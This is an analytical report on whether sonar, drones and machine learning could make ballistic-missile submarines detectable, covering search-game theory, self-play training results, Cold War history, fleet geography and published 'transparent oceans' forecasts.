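Alpern and colleagues analysed a version that is more favourable to the searcher. He can stop searching and wait in ambush, and he is certain to catch the hider if she moves while he waits. She knows how much of the area he has searched since her last move, and he knows when she last moved. The average time to capture falls to two-thirds of the time for a full search, which would be 42 days instead of 62.5. The searcher should ambush more as he clears more of the area, and by the time he has cleared three-quarters of it he should spend half his time waiting.

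The ambush works because every route in this version passes through a few central places, which is true of a strait but not of an open patrol area.

### When both sides choose their depth

A Norwegian simulation, *Simulating ASW* (Andreassen, 2025), tested something similar with realistic sonar. It placed a stationary hunter with an active sonar at the centre of a circle and started a submarine 25 km away on a course through the circle. The hunter won if it detected the submarine on three out of four consecutive pings, enough to start a track. Each side could either vary its depth or stay at a fixed depth that was reasonable for the area, 50 metres for the sonar and 120 metres for the submarine.

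Andreassen calculated the varying depths from the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. Each strategy was a list of depths with probabilities, and the computer drew from it at random. The table gives the share of about 184,000 runs in which the hunter started a track.

| | Submarine stays at 120 m | Submarine varies its depth |
|---|---|---|
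| Sonar stays at 50 m | 60% | 51–52% |
| Sonar varies its depth | 69–70% | 61–64% |

Better tactics gave either side eight to ten points when the other did not change its tactics. When both sides improved their tactics, the hunter ended within a few points of where it started. Knowing that day's water conditions, instead of a five-day average, changed the results by only a point or two.

The gain from being the only side to adapt could be larger than these figures. The varying hunter played a strategy that is safe against any opponent, but a hunter who knew that the submarine always stayed at 120 metres could probably have beaten 70%. The submarine also never changed course.

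### Why learners go in circles

A simplified version of the depth contest shows what can go wrong when both sides learn. Suppose a warm layer divides the water, and the submarine and the sonar can each be above or below it. The hunter finds the submarine 80% of the time if the sonar is on the same side of the layer and 20% of the time if it is not.

If submarines stay deep, hunters learn to lower their sonars. Submarines then learn to stay shallow, hunters raise their sonars, and submarines go deep again. Both sides keep learning but neither improves, which researchers call cycling. A related problem is forgetting, in which a hunter that practises only on shallow submarines loses its skill against deep ones.

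At any moment, the side that adapted last has the advantage. If submarines switch between two depths every ten weeks and hunters follow a week later, the hunters search at the right depth nine weeks in ten and find submarines 74% of the time. But if each submarine chooses its depth by coin toss every day, hunters find it 50% of the time, however quickly they retrain. Randomising therefore removes most of the benefit of updating tactics faster.

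Tossing a coin doesn't protect a submarine against better equipment. If a new sonar raises the two detection chances from 80% and 20% to 90% and 40%, the submarine's overall chance of being found rises from 50% to 65%. It can lower that chance again only by changing something physical, such as its noise or its echo.

In *AgilePE*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured cycling and forgetting in two small flying drones. The pursuer tried to keep the evader inside its 60-degree field of view, and the evader tried to slip out. Both trained in a simulated arena of 6 by 6 by 3 metres using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. In the simplest method, self-play, each side always practised against the other's latest version.

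By that measure the pursuer improved greatly. It began with the evader in view 16% of the time, and two training runs ended at 91% and 79%. But much of what each drone had learned was how to beat its current opponent. The pursuer's score against one stored evader from partway through training peaked at 73% and 71% in the two runs, then fell to 54% and 43%. The evader finished worse against a simple scripted pursuer than it began, in view 9.5% of the time at the start, 4% after 2,000 updates and 12.3% at the end.

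A common remedy is to keep a population of old opponents and practise against all of them. In the depth example, a hunter that faces both deep and shallow submarines has to prepare for both. Tang and colleagues tried two versions, one that picked old opponents at random and one that favoured those the drone was losing to. With equal practice, plain self-play had the best average score in both roles, perhaps because practice against weak old opponents is less useful. The comparison used only two runs per method, but it shows that population training is not a reliable remedy.

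Training against a single fixed opponent is even riskier, because a learner can overfit to that opponent's weaknesses. In the simulated network break-in in *Finding Effective Security Strategies through Reinforcement Learning and Self-Play* (2020), an attacker quickly raised its win rate against an unchanging defender. The programs learned mostly deterministic strategies, so an adaptive opponent could have learned to anticipate them.

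A published win rate therefore means little unless we know which side adapted last. In the Chinese study that Chen reported, submarines had a 5% chance of escaping an AI-directed hunt. If the simulated submarine chose from a fixed set of zigzags and decoys while engineers tuned the hunter, that figure partly reflects the hunter's advantage of adapting last.

### Hide-and-seek at OpenAI

In the best-known experiment on hiders and finders learning together, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained teams of one to three simulated hiders and seekers (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). The arena contained walls, movable boxes and two ramps. At each moment, the hiders scored a point if no seeker could see any of them and lost one otherwise, and the seekers' scores were the reverse. The players got no reward for using the boxes or ramps. For the first 40% of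 each game, the hiders could move freely while the seekers had to stay still.

| Phase | Began after | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Start | Hiders locked boxes together into shelters |
| Shelters | 25 million games | Seekers climbed in using ramps |
| Ramps | 100 million | Hiders moved the ramps far away and locked them |
| Locked ramps | 110 million | Seekers climbed onto boxes and rode them to the shelter |
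| Box surfing | 380 million | Hiders locked every box before building |
| Locked boxes | Later | No new strategy appeared |

Within about 10 million games, the hiders learned to lock the ramps, but the seekers needed another 270 million to get past this defence by box surfing. Baker and colleagues had expected locked ramps to be the last phase. Box surfing was possible because a quirk in the simulation let a player standing on a box push itself and the box along together. A long stable period is therefore weak evidence that a contest is over, particularly when nobody has fully explored the physics.

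The hiders' score kept falling even after they discovered a countermeasure, which was to lock the boxes, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock them all. A navy can have the same problem if it knows how to defeat a new sensor but needs ten years to refit its fleet.

The experiment is a poor guide to who would win at sea, because the two sides learned at the same rate, received their scores immediately, and could practise hundreds of millions of times. During training, the part of the program that evaluated each position had information about the whole arena, including players who were out of sight. Fewer phases appeared when the arena had fewer random variations.

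### Learned hunts under water

Most experiments with underwater vehicles study pursuit rather than search, because the hunters are given the target's position. Sui, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-AUV Hunting Strategy Based on Regularized Competitor Model in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated drones to catch one evader. The evader tried to reach an exit, while the hunters tried to surround the evader and get at least one drone within a metre of it. Both sides used the same algorithm and learned at the same time, so neither trained against a fixed opponent.

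The hunters came out ahead over 500 games. A team of four made its first catch in game 21 and a team of six in game 3, and later catches took less time and shorter paths. But the hunters were also faster than the evader, at 2.6 or 2.7 metres a second against 2.5. The evader always started at the same point, about 520 metres from its exit. The lone hunter started about 425 metres from that exit, so it could have won by going straight there and waiting. An SSBN has no single exit for hunters to guard, and they don't know where it is.

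*Adaptive AUV Hunting Policy with Covert Communication via Diffusion Model* (2025) points out that a target which intercepts the hunters' messages can change its escape plan and significantly reduce their chance of success. The paper proposes training the hunters to coordinate covertly. A drone network at sea would face the same risk of interception if it used sound to communicate.

Research on placing sonars still tends to assume a submarine that doesn't learn. *Analysis of sonar dipping regimes by analytical means* (van der Merwe, 2025) reviews work on helicopters that lower a sonar into the water, listen, and fly on. In Danskin's *A Helicopter Versus Submarine Search Game* (1968), a submarine that has just been sighted picks a speed and direction for its escape. The helicopter should check the fastest escapes first, then spiral in towards slower ones. The submarine in this game never changes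 course, though a real one would hear each ping and could turn away.

Van der Merwe calculated how much sea a helicopter can cover in a 2.7-hour flight, at 168 km/h and with 3.5 minutes for each dip. If the sonar detects everything within 20 km, the best plan is 12 dips, one every 10 minutes 55 seconds, which covers about 13,200 square kilometres. Waiting one second longer between dips leaves no time for the last one and loses 8% of the area. By the same method, a sonar with a range of 2 km could cover only about 415 square kilometres, roughly 1/32 as much. Software can perfect the timing, but range matters far more. These areas are upper limits, because the calculation assumes the target doesn't try to avoid the helicopter.

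Developers are also applying machine learning to help submarines. UDT's *Decision Support for Submarine Torpedo Countermeasures using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a talk at an undersea defence conference, describes software that advises a commander under torpedo attack. One program chooses among several others, each trained to evade a particular kind of threat, and recommends a course and countermeasures to the commander. The developers tested it in simulation. It would help a submarine after hunters have found it, but an SSBN depends mainly on staying hidden.

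Klasa and colleagues modelled a submarine and a hunting force moving over a network of points, with each side uncertain of the other's position. They compared three methods that replay a game many times and shift towards the moves that would have done better. The method that sampled the possible games was fastest on every network of points, and the one that used a neural network was by far the slowest, so small tactical problems may not need deep learning.

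They judged their strategies by exploitability, which is how much a perfect opponent could gain by adapting to them. This is a much better test than a win rate because it always lets the opponent respond to the strategy. Any claim that an AI hunter beats submarines would be more convincing with an exploitability figure.

Machine learning also works in larger games with hidden information. *Superhuman AI For Stratego Using Self-play Reinforcement Learning And Test-time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and Hu, 2025) describes a program that plays far better than any human at Stratego, a board wargame in which players can't see the ranks of enemy pieces. Learning can therefore handle bluff and concealment very well. But a Stratego program is trained with the exact rules and the result of every game, and no navy has either advantage against foreign submarines.

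### Lessons from other detection contests

People who make fake images and voices also compete with detectors that learn. These detectors usually do well on fakes from generators in their training data and worse on fakes from new ones, much as a sonar classifier is less accurate on an unfamiliar class of submarine. But a forger can often test many fakes on a public detector and publish one that passes, while a submarine's crew can't test their boat's noise on an enemy's secret sonar software.

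In steganography, a sender hides a message by making small changes to an ordinary file, such as a photograph. The statistical evidence of tampering grows with the number of changes but shrinks with the square root of the photograph's size. A photograph with 100 times as many pixels can therefore hide a message only about ten times as long at the same risk of detection. The same square root applies to detecting a submarine's hiss, where listening for 100 times as long reveals a signal ten times weaker. But a sender can shorten the message or wait for a better photograph, while a submarine can't stop making noise for its whole patrol. People looking for hidden messages can also create as many labelled examples as they like by hiding messages themselves.

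Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier err. Defences that stopped known attacks of this kind have often failed once researchers designed new attacks against them. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) studied a similar contest, in which one program falsified sensor readings and another used them to steer wind turbines. The original controller did very well with accurate readings, but against four of the adversaries it produced barely more power than turbines with no steering.

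In that experiment, the falsifier ended up dominating under plain self-play. Another training method produced a controller that, after eight rounds, could no longer work with unaltered readings. A sonar with the same fault would raise false alarms in ordinary sea. The falsifier's strength is less relevant to submarines, because it could alter the readings directly, which a submarine can't do.

### What a hider finds out

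A hider can adapt only to what it notices. In *Search-Evasion Game in a Fixed Region*, the evader knows where the searcher set each previous trap. An SSBN has some of this knowledge when hunters use active sonar, because it hears the pings. *Passive Sonar Sensor Placement for Undersea Surveillance* notes that passive sensors give it no such warning.

A crew that comes home without incident learns little about whether it was followed. Suppose an enemy has followed every one of a navy's last 50 patrols, with a 2% chance of giving itself away on each. The chance that the navy notices nothing in all 50 is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Fifty quiet patrols are therefore less than three times as likely if nobody is following as if somebody always is.

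Hiders may learn by other means how easily they can be detected. The Soviet navy seems to have learned how well the Americans could hear its submarines partly from John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist who sold it secrets from the late 1960s until 1985. Without a spy, a leak or a pursuer that carelessly reveals itself, a hider may go on using tactics that stopped working years ago. The best argument for expecting finders to be ahead for a time is that hiders can't respond to improvements in detection they don't know about.

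The hider is protected because good hiding doesn't depend on feedback. The princess's strategy works without any knowledge of the monster's movements, and a submarine that randomises its depth and route doesn't need to know when it was last detected. A navy can also send its own SSNs to hunt its own SSBNs and compare both crews' records afterwards. These exercises provide the feedback that real patrols lack, but only against hunters like its own, so a finder with abilities those hunters lack would still surprise it.

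### What a finder finds out

A finder knows what it detected but rarely what it missed. Four contacts in a year could mean that four submarines passed and the sensors detected them all, or that 40 passed and the sensors detected a tenth.

Comparing detections from two separate sensors can help estimate how many submarines both missed. Suppose one seabed array detects eight submarines in a year, a second array on the same route detects six, and four appear in both lists. The first array caught four of the six that the second detected, or two-thirds. If that rate applies to every submarine, its eight detections imply that about 12 passed. Together the arrays detected ten, so they missed about two. Ecologists use this method to estimate how many animals live in an area.

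The method works only if the arrays miss submarines independently, but a boat too quiet for one array is probably too quiet for the other, so the method fails for the quietest submarines, which matter most. If another ten very quiet submarines had passed without either array detecting them, the records would be identical and the estimate would still be 12.

Sweden faced this problem for years. In 1980 its navy hunted for several weeks for what it later judged to be two foreign submarines near its largest naval base, and other incidents followed into the early 1990s. Bergsten, Schubert and Svensson's *Applying Data Mining and Machine Learning Techniques to Submarine Intelligence Analysis* describes how the Swedish defence establishment searched its reports for patterns. Some methods produced interesting information, but most of the key questions remained unanswered. Modern software could read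 the reports far better, but there would still be no reliable record of which ones described real submarines.

Finders have one source of feedback on SSBNs that Sweden lacked. Satellite images can show which boats are in port, so an attacker can estimate how many are at sea. If five are missing from port and it is following three, it knows it isn't tracking the other two. This gives the attacker a reason not to strike, but it doesn't provide labelled recordings of the missing boats for training a detector.

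A hider who doesn't know whether anyone is listening can behave as if someone is. But an attacker who is unsure of its detections can't prudently assume they are correct, because a disarming strike requires it to be right about every boat.

### Speed of adaptation and physical limits

Finders can probably update their software faster. The crews at RIMPAC used a system designed to be retrained on new recordings in minutes, while an SSBN on patrol avoids transmitting and has little new information to learn from. Against an SSBN that randomises well, faster retraining brings little tactical benefit. It matters more when it improves the detector itself, because the submarine can't counter a better detector by changing depth at random, and its hull stays in service for decades.

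Finders can't extend such a lead indefinitely, because no detector can outperform the likelihood-ratio test on a given recording. Hiders face limits too, since a large steel hull always has some echo and some magnetic field. But once a submarine is nearly as quiet as the background noise, the finder needs more hardware and time for every further gain.

The historical record fits this picture, though it predates most use of machine learning. The security analyst Sebastian Brixey-Williams writes that the advantage in anti-submarine warfare has moved back and forth, but that hiding has generally been easier than finding. He attributes this to the ocean, which is wide, deep, dark, noisy and cluttered. Machine learning can help finders cope with the noise and clutter, but they still have a vast ocean to search.

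## How geography and fleet size decide who benefits

The same detection technology can expose one navy's SSBNs and leave another's hidden. In 1964 a US congressman, Robert Sikes, said that if American anti-submarine warfare (ASW) really worked, America's own Polaris missile submarines would be in danger too. Rear Admiral E. B. Hooper, who directed the Navy's ASW research, answered that the situation was not symmetrical. "Geography is greatly in our favor," he said. *The Third Battle* (Cote 2003), a history of the US Navy's Cold War contest with Soviet submarines, quotes the exchange.

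### Why Soviet submarines were easier to hear

Nuclear power at first seemed to help the hider greatly, because the first nuclear submarine, the American Nautilus, never had to come up for air. In an early exercise it made simulated attacks on 16 ships. But early nuclear submarines ran coolant pumps and reduction gears all the time, which produced steady low-frequency tones, whereas a diesel-electric submarine is loud only while it runs its engines to recharge its batteries. Listeners can pick out such a tone by filtering out other frequencies. If noise is spread evenly over a 100 Hz band and the tone fits within 1 Hz, listening only to that 1 Hz removes 99% of the noise and improves the signal-to-noise ratio by 20 dB.

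The US Navy built this narrowband listening into its SOSUS arrays. It laid a test array off the Bahamas in 1951 and had covered both American coasts by 1958. A typical array had 40 hydrophones along 300 metres of cable, in a deep layer of water that carries low-frequency sound a long way. In early experiments, listening for the hiss of ships' propellers gave ranges of about 100 miles, and listening for tones could extend that across an ocean basin.

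Soviet SSBNs leaving their northern ports had to pass Norway, and then the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open Atlantic. America's allies controlled the coasts along the way and let the US Navy bring the cables from its listening arrays ashore. The Navy placed an array off northern Norway in 1964 and opened a station in Iceland in 1966. American SSBNs had much easier access to deep water, and the Soviet Union had few allies along their routes.

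American submarines were also quieter, though not at first. The US Navy soon discovered that passive sonar could detect its own first SSBNs at long range, according to The Diplomat's *Why China's SSBN Force Will Fall Short for the Foreseeable Future* (2019), which summarises a later article by Cote. The Navy then made its boats quieter. The Thresher class of attack submarines, for example, carried its machinery on a flexible raft that kept vibration away from the hull. Robert Morse, a senior Navy official, told Congress in 1965 that there was "no real magic" in the technology. He credited years of attention to mountings and pipes, and good measurements of the Navy's own boats. By listening to those boats, the Navy had learned which machines to fix.

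From the early 1960s to the late 1970s, American forces aimed to trail Soviet nuclear submarines throughout their deployments, ready to attack them, according to *Is America's Dominance Below the Seas Coming to an End?*, from the Washington defence think tank CSBA. But in October 1962, before the Norwegian array existed, five Soviet submarines sailed from the Arctic to the Caribbean, and the Americans detected them only when they met the ships enforcing the quarantine of Cuba.

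### How the Soviet Navy closed the gap

The Soviet Navy first avoided the arrays by building longer-range missiles. Its Delta-class SSBNs carried missiles with a range of about 4,000 miles, which could reach the United States from the Barents Sea, so the submarines no longer had to cross the barriers. Cote describes this as a fundamental shift for the US Navy, which had to give its attack submarines a much larger role in strategic ASW.

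The Soviet Navy then made its boats quieter. CSBA dates the start of the decline in the American advantage to the mid-1970s, after the Walker spy ring alerted the Soviet Navy. The Soviet Union also obtained quieting technology from several sources. The resulting Akula and Sierra attack submarines were much quieter than their predecessors, according to the Naval Submarine League. Cote finds that the American advantage stayed largely intact until the mid-1980s, when the first truly quiet Soviet boats entered service.

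These dates are consistent with the Soviet Navy needing about ten years to turn what it learned into new submarines. A navy that discovered today that machine-learning detectors could detect its SSBNs might face a similar delay in building new submarines, although it could change its patrol areas much sooner.

### Why new sensors may help the defender first

Russia still keeps most of its SSBNs in bastions, and China appears to be doing the same. Stefanick argues, mostly on logistical grounds, that sensors, drones and algorithms will protect submarines near home more quickly and cheaply than they will threaten submarines far away. He therefore expects SSBNs to remain a reliable second-strike force for at least 20 years.

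Active sonar is the clearest example of the defender's advantage in a bastion. An SSN hunting there can't use it without revealing itself, but the defender can. In multistatic sonar, one device emits sound and silent receivers elsewhere listen for echoes. The SSN hears the source but doesn't know where the receivers are, so it can't easily turn to the angle that reflects the least sound towards them. Stefanick cites reports that Russia has developed a seabed network called Harmony, with active and passive sensors and a control centre on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. China is building its own network in the South China Sea.

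Distance matters for drones too. The large UUV in the Dalian Naval Academy's study could travel about 2,780 km at five knots. After the trip there and back, it would have 2,580 km left for patrolling an area 100 km from base, but only 780 km for an area 1,000 km away. The distant navy therefore needs more than three times as many drones to keep one on patrol, and the gap would grow if the defender installed charging stations.

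The defender also has better data for training its detectors. A fixed hydrophone records the same stretch of sea for years, and the defender knows which of its own ships passed and when. This removes much of the domain shift that a visiting submarine's detectors face. Bossér and colleagues gained 4 dB by fitting a noise model to recordings with no target in them, and a bastion's owner can collect as many of those as it likes. But it lacks recordings of American SSNs, which are very quiet and avoid being heard. Stefanick claims only that machine learning probably helps the defender somewhat more, and notes that nobody has comprehensively tested how well these methods work when sea conditions change.

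Local knowledge of the sea may matter more than a better algorithm. On the slope east of Hainan, where China bases SSBNs, transmission loss can change by 20 to 30 dB with a small change in direction. Noise in the deep central South China Sea can vary by a factor of 100, or 20 dB, between winter and summer. Both differences are several times larger than the 4 dB gain. A navy that has mapped these differences can choose where to put its sensors and where to hide its SSBNs.

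Control of the air lets the defender follow up a weak contact. A seabed sensor might detect an SSN only briefly, but a helicopter can reach the area quickly and drop sonobuoys. Aircraft supporting the SSN would have to fly within range of the defender's missiles.

### Who finds whom first

An SSN searching a bastion is also a hider, because the defender is looking for it. Suppose the defender's sensors find the SSN at an average rate of a times per day, and the SSN finds the SSBN at a rate of b. If both searches are random, the chance that the defender succeeds first is

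P = a / (a + b)

In any short period, the chances of the two events are always in the ratio a to b, so the chance that the first detection is the defender's is a / (a + b), whenever it happens. Stefanick takes this result from Koopman.

The random-search law gives both rates. An SSN with detection range R and speed v sweeps 2Rv square kilometres an hour in an area A, so b is 2Rv/A. If the defender has n fixed sensors, each able to detect the SSN within a range r, then a is 2nrv/A. The speed and the area cancel, leaving

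P = n r / (n r + R)

The table uses Stefanick's 10 km for the SSN's range. It uses 4 km for the defender's, because he reports active sonar ranges of 3.5 to 5 km in the Yellow Sea. The last column assumes five separate patrol areas, with one SSN, one SSBN and the same number of sensors in each.

| Sensors in each area | SSN found first | SSNs find all five SSBNs before being found |
|---|---|---|
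| 1 | 29% | 19% |
| 5 | 67% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 80% | 0.03% |
| 25 | 91% | Less than 0.001% |

With ten sensors in an area of 600,000 square kilometres, the defender would find the SSN after 31 days on average. The SSN would need 125 days to find the SSBN. The defender needs to cover only a small part of the sea, because the SSN keeps coming near the sensors as it searches.

If machine learning then gives both sides a 3 dB gain, the SSN's passive range grows by 41% under spherical spreading, but the defender's active range grows by only 19%, because an active pulse weakens on the way out and on the way back. The defender's chance of finding the SSN first falls from 80% to 77%. Equal progress in software can therefore slightly favour the hunting SSN, but the defender needs only two more sensors to restore its original chance.

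To sink a detected SSN, the defender must still identify it and reach it before the contact goes stale, and false alarms could send the defender's aircraft to the wrong place. The SSN's crew may also know where some sensors are and avoid them. Bryan Clark and Timothy Walton of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, have proposed using decoys, jamming and drones to help American submarines enter bastions. An attacker can also cut a sensor network's cables. Stefanick cites a 2021 report that someone had cut the cables of a Norwegian undersea surveillance network.

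### Small seas and trailing from port

Bastions give hunters less sea to search, but they also let the defender concentrate its sensors. Two SSNs take 62.5 days on average to find an SSBN in 600,000 square kilometres. If the SSBN kept to a tenth of that area, they would take about six days. But the same number of sensors in that smaller area would also find the SSNs ten times as quickly, so the odds of the SSBN being found first wouldn't change. The SSBN would be in more danger if the attacker destroyed the sensors early in a war, because it would then be in a small sea with much less protection. Stefanick suggests that some boats might leave a bastion during a long war, partly to make missile defence harder.

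A more serious objection is that hunters may never need to search, because they can trail SSBNs from port. James Fanell, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that the Navy should trail every Chinese SSBN on patrol. He argued that the boats were not loud enough for the Navy to be sure of finding them once a crisis had begun.

If a navy needs three SSNs to keep one in position, trailing five SSBNs would take 15. In 2022 the US Navy had 50 SSNs, about half of them in the Pacific, compared with 96 across the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985. A war over Taiwan would also require SSNs to sink ships and protect aircraft carriers.

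Hunters can also lose a trail. Suppose each trail has a 1% chance of breaking on any day of a 70-day patrol, and the hunters can't recover it. Over the patrol, they would be following a given SSBN about 72% of the time, and all five at once only about 20% of the time. Defenders can raise the daily risk of a break near their ports, where they know the SSBN's route and can concentrate sensors, patrol boats and minehunting drones.

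Geography can also help finders. Since Finland joined NATO, Russia's most sensitive northern submarine bases have been within 200 km of alliance territory, and Finland lets American surveillance aircraft use its airspace.

### One boat or five

Countries with small SSBN fleets face a different problem, because an attacker may have only one submarine to find.

| Country | SSBNs | Where they hide |
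|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 | Tens of millions of km² of the Atlantic and Pacific |
| Russia | 11 in 2023 | About 3 million km² near the Arctic and Pacific coasts |
| China | 6 in 2022 | About 3 million km² of nearby seas |
| Britain | 4, usually with one on patrol | Open ocean |
| France | 4, with at least one on patrol | Open ocean |
| India | At least 2 | Mainly the Indian Ocean |
| Pakistan | None; plans to put cruise missiles on diesel-electric boats | Arabian Sea |

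The random-search law shows how much the number of SSBNs matters. In the next table, the attacker always has ten SSNs with Stefanick's speed and detection range. If there are several SSBNs, each patrols its own equal share of the area, and the attacker divides its SSNs equally among those shares.

| SSBNs at sea | Total patrol area | All found in 60 days | All found in 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
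| 1 | 600,000 km² | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 5 | 3 million km² | 9% | 75% |
| 1 | 10 million km² | 25% | 58% |
| 5 | 10 million km² | 0.1% | 6% |

A single SSBN in a small sea is highly vulnerable. A lone boat is much safer in the open ocean, but still has a one in four chance of being found within 60 days. That estimate is generous to an attacker such as Russia, whose submarines probably can't hear a British or French SSBN from 10 km away. However, it leaves out boats in port, which an attacker could destroy at the outset.

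If Britain had two SSBNs instead of one patrolling the 10 million square kilometres, the chance of losing every boat at sea within 60 days would fall from 25% to 6%. Making a lone boat 6 dB quieter would cut it only to 13%. A government worried about better sensors might therefore gain more from having enough crews and spare parts to put a second boat to sea than from further quieting.

Trailing is most worrying for countries with small fleets. Britain and France each send out their SSBNs from a single, well-known base, and an attacker that followed one boat would know where the country's whole force at sea was. This is why Britain, whose deterrent depends on hiding, still wants the better sensors that Atlantic Net would provide.

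The United States has the easiest position because it can put several SSBNs in a vast area without escorts, which leaves the rest of its navy free for other work. Russia and China have to use ships, aircraft and attack submarines to guard their bastions. Cheaper seabed sensors and drones would free some of those forces, so new detection technology could be worth more to Russia and China than to the United States.

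Specialists disagree about how vulnerable China's submarines are now. The Strategist's *China’s deep difficulty*, an Australian commentary, argues that they are relatively noisy and as vulnerable to American nuclear attack submarines as Soviet boats were. Stefanick cites Chinese claims of quieter designs and American experts who think China is close to building world-class nuclear submarines. Both views can be partly right, because a submarine may be loud enough to follow from port in peacetime but too quiet to find again in a crisis.

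For India and Pakistan, missile range determines how much sea a submarine can hide in. A submarine threatening a target on a straight coast can patrol anywhere in a half-circle whose radius is the missile's range, so doubling the range quadruples the area. Pakistan's submarine-launched cruise missile has a reported range of 450 km, which gives a patrol area of about 320,000 square kilometres. India's first submarine-launched ballistic missile reaches about 750 km, which gives about 880,000 square kilometres. Its successor, with a range of about 3,500 km, would give 19 million square kilometres, before subtracting land.

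Pakistan's diesel-electric boats would also have to run their engines regularly near the surface, in waters that Indian patrol aircraft can reach. Software that reliably recognised these short periods of noise could do more harm to Pakistan's deterrent than to America's. But neither India nor Pakistan has many submarines or aircraft to spare for hunting, so better detectors would be of limited use to them.

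### Noisier and warmer seas

Changes in ocean noise affect some fleets more than others. Noise in the Barents Sea, where part of Russia's northern fleet hides, has recently risen by about 10 dB per decade as shipping has increased. At that rate, four years of extra noise would cancel a 4 dB gain in processing. The noise also makes it harder for Russia's passive arrays to hear an intruding SSN, although its active sonar would be less affected if it used higher frequencies than the ships' noise.

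Warming changes how sound travels through the ocean. In *Climate Change and Military Power*, Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2024) used computer models to compare transmission loss in 1970–1999 with projected loss in 2070–2099. They simulated three areas in the North Atlantic and three in the Western Pacific, varying only the water's temperature and salinity.

| Area | Change in acoustic detection by 2070–2099 |
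|---|---|
| Greenland Sea | Moderately harder |
| Atlantic beyond the Bay of Biscay | Significantly harder |
| Atlantic near Tenerife | Little change |
| Sea of Japan | Moderately more transmission loss |
| Philippine Sea | Moderately more transmission loss |
| South China Sea | No significant increase in loss |

Under spherical spreading, each extra 3 dB of transmission loss shortens detection range by 29%. Warming increases this loss most in waters close to France and Britain, so it could help their SSBNs hide, but it could also help Russian submarines approach them. China's southern bastion gains almost nothing.

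The simulations leave out changes in noise and improvements in sensors, so they don't predict whether submarines will be harder to find overall. The change is also slow, as the two periods are a century apart. But according to Shrikumar in *The Sea Got Darker*, the SSBN classes the nuclear powers are now building will serve well into the 2080s, so their last crews will sail in the conditions Gilli and colleagues modelled.

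## Why published forecasts disagree

Published forecasts range from transparent oceans in the 2030s to no serious threat to SSBNs for decades. The forecasters have mostly seen the same public evidence about sonar, drones and AI, but they disagree about whether rapid progress in computing and sensing is a reason to expect equally rapid progress in finding submarines, even when nobody can name a sensor that would deliver it. They also mean different things by "transparent".

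### An 80% chance by the 2050s

*Transparent Oceans?* (2020), an Australian National University report by Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, makes the most detailed argument for transparency. They asked whether broad fields of science would advance far enough for a state to build a "dense, adaptive sensing mesh" of satellites, aircraft, drones and seabed sensors. They avoided judging particular devices because they thought nobody could predict science in detail more than about a decade ahead.

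The team chose ten issues that bear on the answer, such as batteries, underwater communication and the hider's countermeasures. Each issue had two possible outcomes, which started at 50% each. The team then judged how strongly each issue would influence others, usually giving 90% to fields that had advanced quickly and 75% to fields that had advanced steadily. They also added opinions from 16 papers and articles, weighted by how reliable they considered each source. The Intelfuze software combined all this using subjective logic, a kind of probability calculus that also tracks how uncertain each probability is.

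| Assumption | Chance of transparent oceans | Certainty of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All issues count | 80% | 79% |
| Finder has no geographical advantage | 71% | 70% |
| Hider makes no progress on countermeasures | 88% | 77% |
| Neither | 83% | 65% |

Countermeasures lower the chance only from 88% to 80%, so Bradbury and colleagues conclude that the hider's future task "may be insuperable", even though Western submarines became orders of magnitude harder to hear during the Cold War.

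That conclusion depends heavily on the team's inputs. Three issues feed directly into the final question. Geography and the ability to integrate sensors each push towards transparency with a strength of 90%, while countermeasures push the other way with a strength of 75%. If the team had judged countermeasures to be stronger, the eight-point gap would have been wider, so the gap follows from that judgement and doesn't test it.

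The literature adds less than it seems to. The 16 sources supply 29 opinions, but 13 come from two reports, a 2015 study by Bryan Clark and a 2016 paper by David Hambling. Clark's study covers eight of the ten issues and is the only source on batteries. When it came out, Breaking Defense reported that new technologies were already making submarines much easier to detect, so the model partly repeats an earlier forecast. Of the 26 opinions on whether detection technology will advance far enough, none is unfavourable and 23 are set at 90%.

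Some sources also have little to do with submarines. Boussarie's 2018 study, which identified sharks from traces of DNA in seawater, counts as 90% support for the claim that new sensors will detect the next generation of quiet submarines. The study's 95% reliability score may be fair for its findings about sharks, but that doesn't make it good evidence about submarines.

Two other sources concern antineutrinos, particles that a reactor emits and no hull can block. *Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos* (2026) revisits this idea with newer detectors, and describes the conclusion of a Cold War study by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, as "rather negative". Antineutrinos are hard to detect because they pass through detectors as easily as through hulls. A 1,000-tonne detector 10 km from a reactor running at 20 megawatts would register about one every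 four or five days, even if it caught every reaction inside it. An SSBN at five knots covers about 1,000 km in that time.

The model's structure also affects its forecast. A sensing mesh needs good sensors, communications, energy storage and integration all at once, but the model treats each only as something that makes success more likely. If the four were independent requirements, each with a 90% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all of them would be 66%. At 75% each, it would be 32%. Progress in one field probably goes with progress in the others, so the true chance would be higher, but treating the four as requirements instead can still change the forecast by tens of percentage points.

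### Transparency in the 2030s

Stupples, a professor of electronic and radio engineering in London, gives a much earlier date. He writes that by the 2030s the oceans may become as transparent to sensors as the skies became to radar. Satellites would flag anomalies, swarms of uncrewed vessels would investigate them, and AI would combine the data and predict where submarines were going.

He names specific sensors, so readers can check his claims. He says quantum magnetometers could in theory detect a steel hull tens of kilometres away. A hull's magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, so at 20 km it is 8,000 times (78 dB) weaker than at 1 km. Swarms of magnetometers could cancel some natural magnetic noise, but 78 dB is a very large loss to make up.

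He also expects ordinary internet cables to act as hydrophones. In distributed acoustic sensing, a laser measures the tiny strains that sound causes in a cable's optical fibres. A 6,000 km cable that could detect an SSBN within 5 km on either side would cover 60,000 square kilometres, or 0.6% of a 10-million-square-kilometre patrol area. Such a cable might be useful across a strait or outside a port, but in the open ocean it would detect a submarine only as the submarine crossed it, and the position would soon be out of date.

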